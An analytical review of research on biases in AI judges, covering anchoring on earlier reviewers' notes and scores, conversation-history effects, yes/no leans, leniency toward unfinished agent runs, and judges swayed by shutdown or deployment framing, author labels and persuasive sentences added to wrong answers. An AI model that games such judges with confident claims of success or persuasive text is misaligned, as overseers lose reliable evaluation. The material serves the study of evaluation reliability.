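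Deference to the expert explains why further investigation didn't protect the Claude judges. A judge that defers despite having the right evidence won't necessarily change its verdict when it gets more of the same evidence. The flip rate rose with the number of turns these judges took (correlations of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet). It fell for GPT-OSS (−0.27) and Qwen3 (−0.12), which would make sense if some of their errors came from stopping too soon.

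Brown and colleagues conclude that a note most affects the judges that investigate hardest, but the correlations don't show that investigation does any harm. They are weak, with the number of turns accounting for only about 5% of the variation in whether a Claude judge flipped. Nobody controlled how long a judge worked, and difficult runs probably lead both to more checking and to less certain verdicts. A false note can also lengthen the work, as it did with the migration, where the judge went back to reconcile its count with the expert's claim. Assigning judges at random to short or long investigations would separate these possibilities.

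Notes sometimes led to better checks. One web-research answer claimed that the film director Ari Aster had put *Fanny and Alexander* on a list of favourite films. The website blocked the page, and without a note the judge assumed that the claim was true. With a failure note, it found an archived copy, saw that the film wasn't on the list and correctly failed the answer. When notes corrected wrong verdicts, the classifying models attributed 33% of the corrections to a new check of this kind, 38% to the judge reconsidering evidence it already had, and 29% to the judge deferring to a note that happened to be right. The human experts who reassessed research proposals also looked more closely after seeing a colleague's lower score.

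### Do low scores pull harder than high ones?

Earlier reviewers often leave a number instead of a note. People's estimates tend to shift toward a number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a demonstration by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The typical guess was 25% after the 10 and 45% after the 65.

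Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight judges score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score that the experimenters had picked at random between 0 and 3.99. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with this information than without it. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points.

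This test can't show whether high earlier scores would have raised ratings as much as low ones lowered them, because every earlier score was a failing one. Kapetanovic and colleagues chose failing scores to match a workflow in which work that passes isn't reviewed again. They did rule out that ratings dropped only because those near the top had no room to rise. Among the 60 combinations of judge and text with an average baseline between 3.0 and 4.5, ratings fell in 50, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points.

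The judges may have responded more to the news that a text had failed than to the score it received. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt said only that it was a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score. Its rating hardly changed whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, but a judge that averaged its own opinion with the earlier score would have given a much lower rating after a 1.0. On a summary, though, GPT-4.1's rating rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, so the number sometimes matters too.

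Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested category labels on real messages that people had classified as compliant, "drifting" or prohibited. When the prompt included a wrong earlier label, GPT-4.1 switched to it in 17 of the 167 cases (10%) that it got right without it. The wrong label could be milder or harsher than the correct one, and the published rate combines both.

Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, tested the effect of supplying scores both higher and lower than the judges' own. Their judges first gave scores from 1 to 4 to 98 health research papers that experts had already reviewed. Preiss and Yang then added the experts' rounded score to the prompt, attributed it to a specialised model, and told the judge to depart from it only on substantial evidence. In the main analysis, with Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected 31 of 68 ratings that had been too low and 38 of 82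 that had been too high. Both rates are 46%, so lower scores had no more influence than higher ones.

The comparison is fairly even because most of the experts' scores were close to 3, which left room for errors on both sides. But the supplied scores were correct, so the paper itself may have helped persuade the judge, unlike in the experiments with false notes. The judge was also fairly unresponsive to the supplied scores. When Preiss and Yang supplied every score from 1 to 4 in turn, its rating matched the supplied score 32% of the time, compared with 25% for a judge that ignored the scores.

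The written reviews were less even than the scores. Where the judge had rated a paper too low, its reviews covered 76% to 79% of the strengths the experts mentioned. Where it had rated a paper too high, they covered only 20% to 24% of the experts' criticisms, even when the supplied score had corrected the rating. Preiss and Yang suggest that revising upward suits the positive style that language models learn in training, while revising downward requires finding specific faults, which the judge often fails to do. A judge may therefore lower its score in response to a supplied one without identifying what is wrong with the paper.

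### Earlier verdicts on code

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, compared prompts containing a good or bad earlier verdict with a neutral prompt. Eight models looked for security flaws in 435 pieces of code that had one and 435 that didn't. Some prompts included a claim that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". Others included a milder claim that the code had, or had not, passed the checks done before code is added to a project.

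Averaged over both wordings, the alarming verdict had more effect on DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the reassuring one had more effect on Qwen3 Coder and two Llama models. For the other three, the two effects were about equal in size but not always in the expected direction. When an earlier analysis had explicitly marked the code as vulnerable, the share of real flaws that GPT-5.2 caught was 9 percentage points lower than with the neutral prompt.

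The wording changed the effect of good news more than that of bad news. For five of the models, the explicit "SAFE" moved the share of flaws detected by 11.1 points on average, while the milder "passed" moved it by 4.1. The alarming verdict moved it by 8.0 points in either wording. These models therefore reacted more to good news than to bad when the verdict was explicit, and more to bad news than to good when it was mild. The averages exclude the two models that reacted in the opposite direction to an explicit verdict, as well as one of the Llama models.

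Diagnosticity could explain the difference. Most code passes routine checks, so a pass is weak evidence that it is secure, whereas a failure indicates a problem, however mildly it is worded. But the warnings didn't help the models find flaws more accurately. Whenever a cue raised the share of flawed code they flagged, it raised the share of sound code they flagged by almost exactly as much.

### When the judge can see what other agents thought

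When several agents work on the same question, a judge may see their discussion as well as the final answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had an agent answer a question, read six invented opinions and answer again. The opinions were all correct, all wrong in the same way, or evenly split. Judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the opinions and once after seeing them.

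Wrong opinions swayed the agents more than correct ones on one measure, but less on another. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, a measure of how far the agents' answers supported the chosen falsehood rose from 14% to 33% after wrong opinions and fell only to 9% after correct ones. But similarity to the correct answer, where 1 means identical in meaning, rose from 0.62 to 0.71 after correct opinions and fell only to 0.60 after wrong ones. Agents seem to adopt whatever answer they have just read, so each measure shows a larger effect for opinions that state the answer it tracks.

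Earlier opinions moved the judges' ratings in opposite directions. With Mistral-7B, six correct opinions multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.9, and six wrong ones divided them by the same amount. Gemma-2-9B reacted the other way, by a factor of about 1.4, and Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did too, but more weakly. Qwen2.5-7B hardly reacted on this benchmark, but on two others it moved in the same direction as Mistral. Averaging these judges could show almost no effect even though most of them changed their ratings.

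These opinions are about the question, not the agent's answer, so they aren't favourable or unfavourable cues in the usual sense. Six wrong opinions support an answer that repeats their mistake and contradict one that avoids it, and the analysis doesn't separate the two cases. The analysis also describes each judge's reaction with a single number, which forces correct and wrong opinions to have equal and opposite effects. Guerra and colleagues can therefore show that judges differ in direction, but not whether a judge reacts more strongly to one kind of opinion than the other.

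## Earlier verdicts in the same conversation and the pull towards "no"

An AI judge that grades many items in one conversation sees its own earlier verdicts along with the next item. Temkit measured the effect of these verdicts by having 12 models judge each item both alone and after a history of verdicts on other items. The models answered yes or no to one of three questions: whether some code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was a healthy choice. Each question had 21 test items: seven clearly good, seven clearly bad and seven borderline.

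The histories contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items, each with a verdict. About 90% of the verdicts in a negative history were "no", about 90% of those in a positive history were "yes", and a balanced history had equal numbers of both. Temkit built the histories in advance and gave every item the correct verdict, so a negative history consisted mostly of bad work. Most models judged every test item ten times under each condition, and the experiment produced about 84,000 answers.

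In the paper's main result, negative histories shifted verdicts 1.52 times as far as positive ones. The ratio was 1.44 before Temkit corrected the program that extracts a yes or no from each reply. The program had counted more than 1,600 "yes" answers as "no", and correcting it raised the ratio to 1.62, the figure in the first version of the paper. Adding a twelfth model lowered it to 1.52 in June 2026. Temkit's public code page still gives 2.6.

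Temkit concludes that any history pushes a judge towards "no", and that a negative history pushes hardest. But its own measurements indicate the opposite.

### Which way the verdicts moved

For each model, item and history, Temkit calculates a bias score:

bias score = share of target answers after the history − share of target answers in the baseline

The target answer is "no" for negative and balanced histories, and "yes" for positive ones. The score is above zero if the history made the target answer more common, and below zero if it made that answer less common.

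| History | Average bias score | What the formula implies |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | −0.113 | "No" fell by 11.3 points |
| Balanced | −0.101 | "No" fell by 10.1 points |
| Positive | +0.053 | "Yes" rose by 5.3 points |

Fewer "no" answers mean more "yes" answers, so by this formula all three kinds of history made the judges more willing to approve. For example, a reviewer that had just rejected nine of ten submissions would be more lenient with the next one. Temkit reads the minus signs as a shift towards "no", which would be right only if the target were "yes" in every condition.

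Other results in the paper agree with the formula, though it could be a misprint. In one follow-up, Temkit recorded the probability that a reply would begin with "Yes". For the 21 pieces of code judged alone, this averaged 13% for GPT-4.1 Nano and 14% for Llama 3.2 3B, both small models. It rose after both positive and negative histories. The paper also lists five borderline comments, including "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard", that GPT-4.1 Nano rejected ten times out of ten when judging them alone. After ten mostly negative turns, it approved all five every time. The paper gives each comment a score of −1.

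On the same 21 pieces of code, a balanced history of 50 verdicts produced a score of −0.30 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.45 for Llama 3.2 3B. These scores must mean that "no" became rarer, because a model that says "yes" about 14% of the time can't lower its approval rate by 30 or 45 percentage points. This contradiction was in the first version of the paper and remains in the current one.

The widely quoted average shift of five percentage points also misdescribes the change in "no" answers, because it averages the three scores in the table, one of which counts "yes" answers while the other two count "no". On a common scale, "no" fell by about nine points. The labels for individual models have a similar problem. Temkit calls Qwen3 4B "contrarian" because its average score is positive, although a positive score is defined as conforming to the history.

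### Why a balanced history matters almost as much

A balanced history favors neither verdict, yet it shifted the answers nearly as far as a negative history did. Most of the effect of a negative history therefore can't come from the earlier verdicts being negative.

To test whether any earlier text would have the same effect, Temkit replaced the 50 balanced verdicts with 50 general-knowledge questions and answers, such as the capital of France. "No" answers then fell by only 5 points for GPT-4.1 Nano, which could be chance, and by 18 for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 30 and 45 after balanced verdicts. The comparison shows only that earlier verdicts have a larger effect than unrelated text. It doesn't support Temkit's view that the polarity of the history explains the difference, because a balanced history has no polarity. It also covers only two small models and one kind of task.

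One possible explanation is that the judge learns from the histories what standard to apply. A model that approves 13% of the code must be rejecting much of the clearly good code, which makes up a third of the items, and seeing which submissions passed could correct this. Verdicts on clearly bad items hardly changed, so the extra approvals went to good and borderline work. If this explanation is right, the histories may have made the judges more accurate, but Temkit measured shifts from the baseline, not accuracy.

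Temkit's statistical model implies that approvals of borderline items rose by about 21 points after a negative history, 16 after a balanced one and 4 after a positive one. Compared with a balanced history, a run of rejections made the judges somewhat more lenient and a run of approvals made them considerably stricter. This looks like a contrast effect, in which mediocre work seems better after bad work and worse after good work. Chen and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that judges that had just read high-quality documents judged the next ones more strictly.

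Using the balanced history as the reference also changes which side has the larger effect. On borderline items, negative histories moved approvals by about 5 points from there, and positive ones by about 12. Ahmad and colleagues' experiment with worked examples found something partly similar, in that a set of mostly rejections had almost the same effect as a balanced set. But their judge became more generous after mostly acceptances, while Temkit's became stricter.

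### What a ratio of absolute shifts can show

The ratio of 1.52 comes from 2,733 pairs of shifts. In each pair, the same model judged the same item after a negative and a positive history. Temkit averaged the absolute sizes of the shifts, which were 0.169 for negative histories and 0.111 for positive ones. Pairing the shifts is a sensible precaution because the raw averages, whose ratio is about 2.1, don't cover exactly the same items.

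This shows that negative histories shifted the verdicts more than positive ones did, but not that they made the judges harsher. Suppose a judge approves an item 5 times out of 10 when it sees the item alone, 7 times after a run of rejections and 6 times after a run of approvals. The rejections made the judge more lenient, but the absolute shifts are 0.2 and 0.1, so the ratio is 2, which a reader would take for a strong negativity bias.

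The absolute and signed averages together give a rough estimate of the movement in each direction. After negative histories, shifts towards "yes" contributed about 14 points to the average and shifts towards "no" about 3. After positive histories, they contributed about 8 and 3. Both kinds of history therefore pushed verdicts towards "no" by about the same small amount, and nearly all of the asymmetry comes from negative histories pushing verdicts further towards "yes".

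Some of this movement is random. With ten answers per condition, an item that a judge approves half the time will often score 4 or 6 out of 10 by luck. Over many items, these random shifts cancel out when their signs are kept, but they raise the average absolute shift. If chance adds about the same amount to both averages, it pulls their ratio towards 1, so the true ratio of disturbance could be larger than 1.52.

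### Length, position and uncertain items

A judge's most frequent answer changed, in either direction, in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. The share was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Temkit didn't rerun the baseline to see how many answers would have changed anyway. However, repeated baseline answers matched the majority answer 97% of the time, so chance probably explains little of the change in code review. Missing data is a more serious concern, because about 7% of the replies, including 22% of those from Claude Opus 4.6, contained no clear yes or no. Depending on what those replies would have been, the overall *d* could be anywhere from −0.03 to −0.32, compared with the published −0.17.

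Longer histories had no more effect than shorter ones. The correlation between the number of earlier verdicts and the bias score was almost exactly zero, so most of the shift had already happened by the fifth verdict. Temkit didn't test histories of one to four verdicts. The probabilities changed more with history length than the average verdicts did. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probability of "Yes" rose by another 4 points between 5 and 50 turns of negative history, and by another 13 points with positive history.

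Temkit also placed five negative turns at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end, or spread through it, and filled the other 45 turns with balanced verdicts. The scores for GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B together were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, respectively. Temkit concludes that five biased turns are enough, wherever they appear. But a fully balanced history of 50 turns had produced scores averaging about −0.38 for the same two models on the same code. The five negative turns seem to have added nothing, so this experiment can't show whether their position matters.

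Verdicts moved further on items the model was uncertain about. The average score was −0.041 (*d* = −0.15) when a model had given the same answer every time in the baseline, and −0.135 (*d* = −0.36) when its baseline answers were most divided. This could happen even if a history pushes equally hard on every item, because the same push in log-odds moves a 50% chance further than a 95% one. The difference still matters in practice, since people most need a second opinion on borderline work.

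In real use, the conversation history contains the judge's own earlier answers. Temkit had three models judge all 21 items in one conversation. When the items ran from clearly good to clearly bad, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. Any competent judge would show a similar rise as the items got worse, and the average score differed from that in fresh conversations by only 0.015. When good and bad items alternated, the verdicts didn't drift, but the difference in average score was larger, at 0.116. Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for each item, with balanced ordering as the cheaper option.

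### Disliking the work or preferring the word

Temkit also reversed the question to test whether the asymmetry came from the word "no" or from the idea of rejection. "Is this code production-ready?" became "Should this code be rejected?", so "no" now meant approving the code. If the word causes the asymmetry, histories of "no" should still have the larger effect, and the ratio of absolute shifts should stay above 1. If the idea of rejection causes it, histories of "yes" should now have the larger effect, and the ratio should fall below 1.

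The ratio went from 1.41 to 1.12 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 1.11 to 0.98 for Llama 3.2 3B. Temkit suggests that the word matters more for the first model and the idea of rejection matters more for the second, but describes this as exploratory. With only 21 items per model, none of the four ratios differed reliably from 1, so there was no clear asymmetry to explain, even for the original question. The ratios also don't show direction, so even a clear result would not have shown whether the judges were following the earlier verdicts or moving away from them.

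Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, ran a much larger test of reversed questions, with no conversation history. They asked 14 judges opposite questions about each item, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. The other three tasks tested whether an answer was truthful, whether a sentence was grammatical, and whether a response gave usable help with a prohibited goal. The four tasks had 3,300 items in total. A consistent judge says "yes" to exactly one question in each pair.

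Every judge contradicted itself on some pairs. GPT-5-mini did so least often, on 5.7% of pairs averaged over the four tasks. When Hwang and colleagues repeated the same question, its answers disagreed in only 0.8% of cases. The published rates also imply how often each judge gave the same answer to both questions. The table weights each task by its size.

| Judge | Contradictory pairs | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
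|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.7% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 7.1% | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.2% | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.4% | 1.8% | 6.6% |

OpenAI's models leaned towards "no", while the large Llama and Qwen models leaned towards "yes". The lean affected only a few pairs in a hundred among these five judges. It was much stronger in some small models, such as Qwen2.5-3B, which answered "no" to both questions for nearly half of the items.

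A lean towards "no" is different from harshness, because "no" is favourable to the answer in only one of the two versions of each question. A judge with this lean will seem strict when asked whether an answer is truthful and lenient when asked whether it is untruthful. In one case, GPT-5 judged a response about stealing from a charity. It answered "no" when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, because the plan was too vague. It also answered "no" when asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, because the plan named a specific tactic.

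### Do language models prefer to say "no"?

Temkit explains the supposed pull towards "no" partly by citing earlier evidence that language models prefer negative answers. In one such study, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave moral dilemmas to people and to four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5). The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. To separate this from a preference for the word "yes" or "no", the researchers reworded the questions so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant doing nothing.

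Cheung and colleagues worded the same dilemma in two opposite ways, so that answering "no" to both is contradictory. In an example from the news site 404 Media, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call, and the question is either whether you leave the call to help or whether you stay on it. In an experiment that also included 490 people, the researchers found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", while people did not. The pattern also appeared in everyday conflicts taken from a Reddit forum, according to the psychology news site PsyPost.

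*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether language models share people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey question proposes. Five models classified legal texts in English, German and Polish. They first chose between two options, such as "valid" and "void", and then answered yes/no versions such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, the models answered "no" to the plain yes/no version between 31% and 203% more often than they had chosen the corresponding option. "No" answers also seemed to increase for most models when the question asked whether they disagreed, so Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

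The last comparison doesn't support that conclusion. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means the clause is valid, but Braun compares the number of these answers with the number of times the model had chosen "void". A simpler check is to combine the "agree" and "disagree" versions, since a consistent model would answer "no" to half the questions. The table shows the combined results for the 3,394 English questions that each model answered in both versions.

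| Model | "No" to "agree" | "No" to "disagree" | "No" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 41% | 37% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 58% | 22% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 25% | 47% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62% | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 43% | 51% |

Four of the models said "no" less than half the time, and GPT-4o almost exactly half. In both versions, all five accepted the proposed description less often than when they chose between two named options. So in English, Braun's data suggests that the models were reluctant to accept the description, not that they preferred the word "no". Part of the difference could come from the original format, which always listed the proposed description first.

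More recent tests don't show a general preference for "no" either. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, explains why such a lean is hard to interpret. In an ordinary yes/no question, a model that answers "no" is choosing the word "no", picking the option listed second and rejecting the proposal all at once, so it may be drawn to any of the three.

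Huang separated these effects using 1.35 million answers to 20 moral dilemmas from ten recent models in 23 configurations. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action, and others asked whether it opposed it. Huang reversed the printed order of "yes" and "no" to separate the effect of position from the effect of the word, then replaced the words with the letters A and B and varied which letter meant which answer. Any remaining lean was a preference for affirming or rejecting whatever the question proposed.

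Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1, where negative values indicate a lean towards "no". The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21. When letters replaced the words, the model showed no reliable preference for rejecting. An experimenter who saw only its yes/no answers could easily have misread a preference for the word "no" as a negative attitude.

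GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had the opposite problem. Its yes/no answers showed almost no lean (−0.08), so it would have passed an ordinary test with reversed questions. When it answered with letters, it leaned strongly towards affirming the proposal (+0.42), and it still did when Huang replaced the letters with numbers or symbols. A bias against the word "yes" may have concealed this lean. A developer who checks a judge with yes/no questions and then has it answer with letters may therefore introduce a bias that the check couldn't detect.

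## When AI judges are too lenient or favour good news

Several experiments that check AI judges against known answers have found them too lenient. This doesn't by itself conflict with an asymmetry towards bad signals, because a judge can be too lenient overall and still weigh bad signals more than good ones. A few experiments do conflict with the asymmetry directly, having found that reassurance moves verdicts further than an equally strong warning does.

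### Accepting failed work

Sun and colleagues compared 27 judges of computer-using agents with human annotators and found that 23 recognised successful runs more reliably than failed ones. The exceptions were GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, the judges accepted 23% of the failed runs and rejected 7% of the successful ones, so the imbalance isn't just a result of the benchmark having more failures than successes.

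The most common mistake was accepting a task that the agent hadn't finished, which accounted for two-thirds of all wrong verdicts. Sun and colleagues say this was every judge's most common error, making up at least 48% of its mistakes. That can't be true of GPT-5.2, because its published rates imply about 119 wrong rejections and 45 wrong approvals.

Most judges were even more lenient on 284 runs chosen for being hard to judge. GPT-4o caught only 17% of the failures, and Qwen3-VL-30B only 1.5%. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge, caught 70% of the failures and accepted 70% of the successes. GPT-5.2 caught 77% of the failures but accepted only 30% of the successes.

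The judges read the agent's reasoning and actions at every step, but normally saw only the last five screenshots. Several judges accepted a run in which the agent's account sounded complete, even though a required command never appeared in the terminal. Removing all the reasoning and action text changed 22.7% of verdicts, while selecting screenshots differently changed only 5% to 7%. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the agent's own account, so a confident claim of success misleads them.

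The experiment shows that judges rely on the text, but not that they rely on the claim of success. Much of the text was useful evidence, since accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points without it. Removing the reasoning but keeping the actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. A direct test would give the same failed run two endings, one where the agent says it has finished and one where it admits failure. Judges should probably give the admission more weight than the claim of success, since an agent that has succeeded has little reason to report failure.

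Missing evidence may matter as much as misleading claims. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, 88% of the cases where judges disagreed with the benchmark's own checks were ones where the judges approved a run that the checks had failed. The rate of such approvals rose from 20% to 37% when runs were longer than 16 steps. Five screenshots often aren't enough to confirm that a long task is complete, and judges seem to approve runs when they can't tell whether the task was finished.

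*Judging the Judges* (2024) contains an early attempt to measure what judges do when they can't tell. It assumes that a judge gives the right verdict with probability *P*c and otherwise guesses, answering "correct" with probability *P*+. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepts is then:

wrong answers accepted = (1 − *P*c) × *P*+

A neutral guesser would have a *P*+ of 0.5. The estimate for GPT-4 was 0.69, which implies that it accepted 9% of wrong answers and rejected only 4% of right ones. The estimate for Llama 2 70B was 0.99, which implies that it accepted 34% of wrong answers and rejected less than 1% of right ones. JudgeLM-7B, a small model built for judging, leaned towards rejecting answers, with a *P*+ of 0.19.

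### When most of the work is good

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found a more extreme imbalance in how models judge feedback on code. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then judged one another's feedback. Human experts had checked the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

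Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right more than 92% of the time. A judge that expects most work to be good can reasonably approve when the evidence is unclear, but its approvals then provide almost no information. For example, if a judge accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback, its approval lowers the chance that an item is invalid from 7.5% to about 6%, while its rejection raises that chance to about 34%.

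A lenient judge's "no" is therefore much stronger evidence than its "yes". If a later judge receives these verdicts as notes from an earlier reviewer, it should give the rejections more weight than the approvals.

### Generous grades for code

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports on several months of using AI judges in production. One judge graded code from 1 to 5, and another model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its grades closer to a set of reference scores. In an early prototype, the rewriting model accidentally replaced the grading rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning usable grades, and the software recorded a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's earlier 4s and 5s.

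In one case the code kept reserving memory and never released it, which would eventually crash the service. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while a human expert gave it 1. The judge also gave 4 to a program that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error, and praised this error handling as defensive.

Wahi tightened the score definitions to make the judge less generous. Exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 44.4%, so the stricter wording didn't help. But engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 collections of code, and a model adjusted to match the engineers had scored the rest, so part of the disagreement may come from that model.

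The judges were also sometimes too strict. In contract review, an agent correctly flagged an unlawful 36-month term, but the judge failed the agent for overlooking a stray semicolon. Another judge failed a correct finding because the explanation lacked a standard phrase. Wahi chose these cases to illustrate different faults, so they can't show whether leniency or strictness is more common. They do suggest that a judge may be lenient when it has only general standards to apply and pedantic when it has a reference answer to match.

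### Consequences for the model being judged

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether telling judges the consequences of their verdicts changes those verdicts. Three judges labelled the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The responses included safe answers, refusals, and both subtly and openly harmful answers. The baseline prompt mentioned no consequences. Other prompts added a short note that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

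On HarmBench, a set of dangerous requests, the largest effects were on the subtly harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of these answers that each judge called unsafe.

| Judge | No consequence | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |

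The biggest drop in the table, from 33.1% to 23.3%, came when high scores meant deployment. In their discussion, Gupta and colleagues attribute this drop to the threat of shutdown, but in their tables that threat lowered the figure only to 30.8%.

The average effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report that each kind of consequence reduced unsafe verdicts by about 3 percentage points across HarmBench and WildGuard, another safety benchmark. But the average reduction calculated from their detailed tables is only about 1.6 points, with 2.7 on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard. Across 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, response type and consequence, unsafe verdicts became less common in 46, more common in 16 and did not change in 10.

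Both the shutdown note and the deployment note made the judges more lenient on average. A judge weighing the harm from its mistakes might demand stronger evidence before calling a response unsafe when low scores lead to shutdown, because a false alarm then does more harm. But it should demand less evidence when high scores lead to deployment, since missing an unsafe response becomes more harmful. Gupta and colleagues suggest instead that training has given models a general habit of avoiding conflict when the stakes are high.

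A simpler explanation is that any added note about the evaluation has this effect. The baseline prompt described the judge only as a helpful assistant, while every other prompt also contained the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and a description of the evaluation. No prompt tested a note of similar length that left out the consequences. The judges also became stricter about some responses. On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions, DeepSeek-V3 called 55% of refusals unsafe at baseline and between 59% and 66% with the notes. A judge that was avoiding conflict or protecting the other model should have been more lenient about these refusals too.

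Gupta and colleagues found no hint of the effect in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. They searched the reasoning behind 4,560 judgments for terms suggesting that the judge had considered the consequences, and got no matches. But the terms included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which would probably appear by chance in thousands of discussions of dangerous requests, so the search may not have worked as intended. Even if it did, it covered only one judge, and a judge can take a consequence into account without writing about it.

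### A delay moves verdicts more than a security breach

Shahriar and colleagues tested how earlier verdicts affect the search for security flaws. They also tested reminders about each kind of mistake. In one prompt, they wrote that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly and avoids delays from false alarms. In another, they warned that missing vulnerable code can lead to a security breach and serious damage.

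The reminder about delays reduced the share of flaws detected by an average of 25.4 percentage points compared with a neutral prompt. The warning about breaches also reduced it, instead of raising it, but by only 0.2 points. All eight models caught fewer flaws after the reminder than after the warning. The difference was 21 points for GPT-5.2, 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The warning had little effect even though detection had room to rise much further. When Shahriar and colleagues asked the models to look for violations of secure coding guidelines, detection rose by 16.1 points on average. Asking them to verify that the code followed the guidelines lowered detection by only 3.5 points. The negative wording had the larger effect in this comparison, although the two tasks are not quite the same.

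Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate security review with preventing breaches, so the warning gives them nothing new to consider. Keeping development on schedule is a less common concern. If they are right, a reminder's effect depends more on how much it adds to what the judge already assumes than on whether it is good or bad news. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, also found that framing systematically affected how six language models judged the security of code.

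The reminders concern the consequences of errors and give no evidence about a particular piece of code, so they should affect only the threshold for a verdict. The results fit a change of threshold, because the models also flagged less of the sound code after the reminder about delays. These results are strong evidence against a general negative bias, but they don't show how the same models would weigh a favourable and an unfavourable note from a reviewer.

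### Trusted authors

Labels describing the code's author come closer to a matched test of good and bad signals. In one pair, Shahriar and colleagues attributed the code either to a principal security engineer who had worked at Google's Project Zero, a well-known security team, or to a newly hired junior developer. The senior engineer label had the larger effect on DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Small 3 and the two Llama models. It lowered their detection by 7 to 18 points, while the junior developer label raised it by at most 7.

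The pattern reversed with another pair of authors, a contributor with thousands of accepted changes and a newcomer whose earlier work had been rejected as inefficient. For Mistral Small 3, the experienced contributor lowered detection by 10 points and the newcomer raised it by 15, compared with a drop of 18 and a rise of 6 for the first pair.

The most likely reason is that the good label was more distinctive in one pair and the bad label was more distinctive in the other. A junior developer hasn't done anything wrong, while work at Project Zero is an exceptional qualification. In the other pair, the newcomer has a record of failure and the experienced contributor is fairly ordinary. In each pair, the more distinctive label had the larger effect. The reversal also shows that, at least for Mistral, the junior developer's effect wasn't small because detection had little room to rise, since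 the newcomer raised it much further from the same baseline.

Other models responded differently. GPT-5.2 caught 16 more flaws than at baseline when told the security engineer had written the code. But in nine cases where it had missed the flaw under both the neutral and the junior label, it identified the real problem only twice. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average changed little because its changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. It caught 12 flaws only under the junior developer's name and 15 others only under the engineer's.

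### Persuasive wrong answers

People can also put favourable cues into the answer itself. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to incorrect maths solutions without changing the mathematics. The sentences used seven kinds of appeal, including flattery, pity, an expert's approval and the claim that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. Fourteen judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5.

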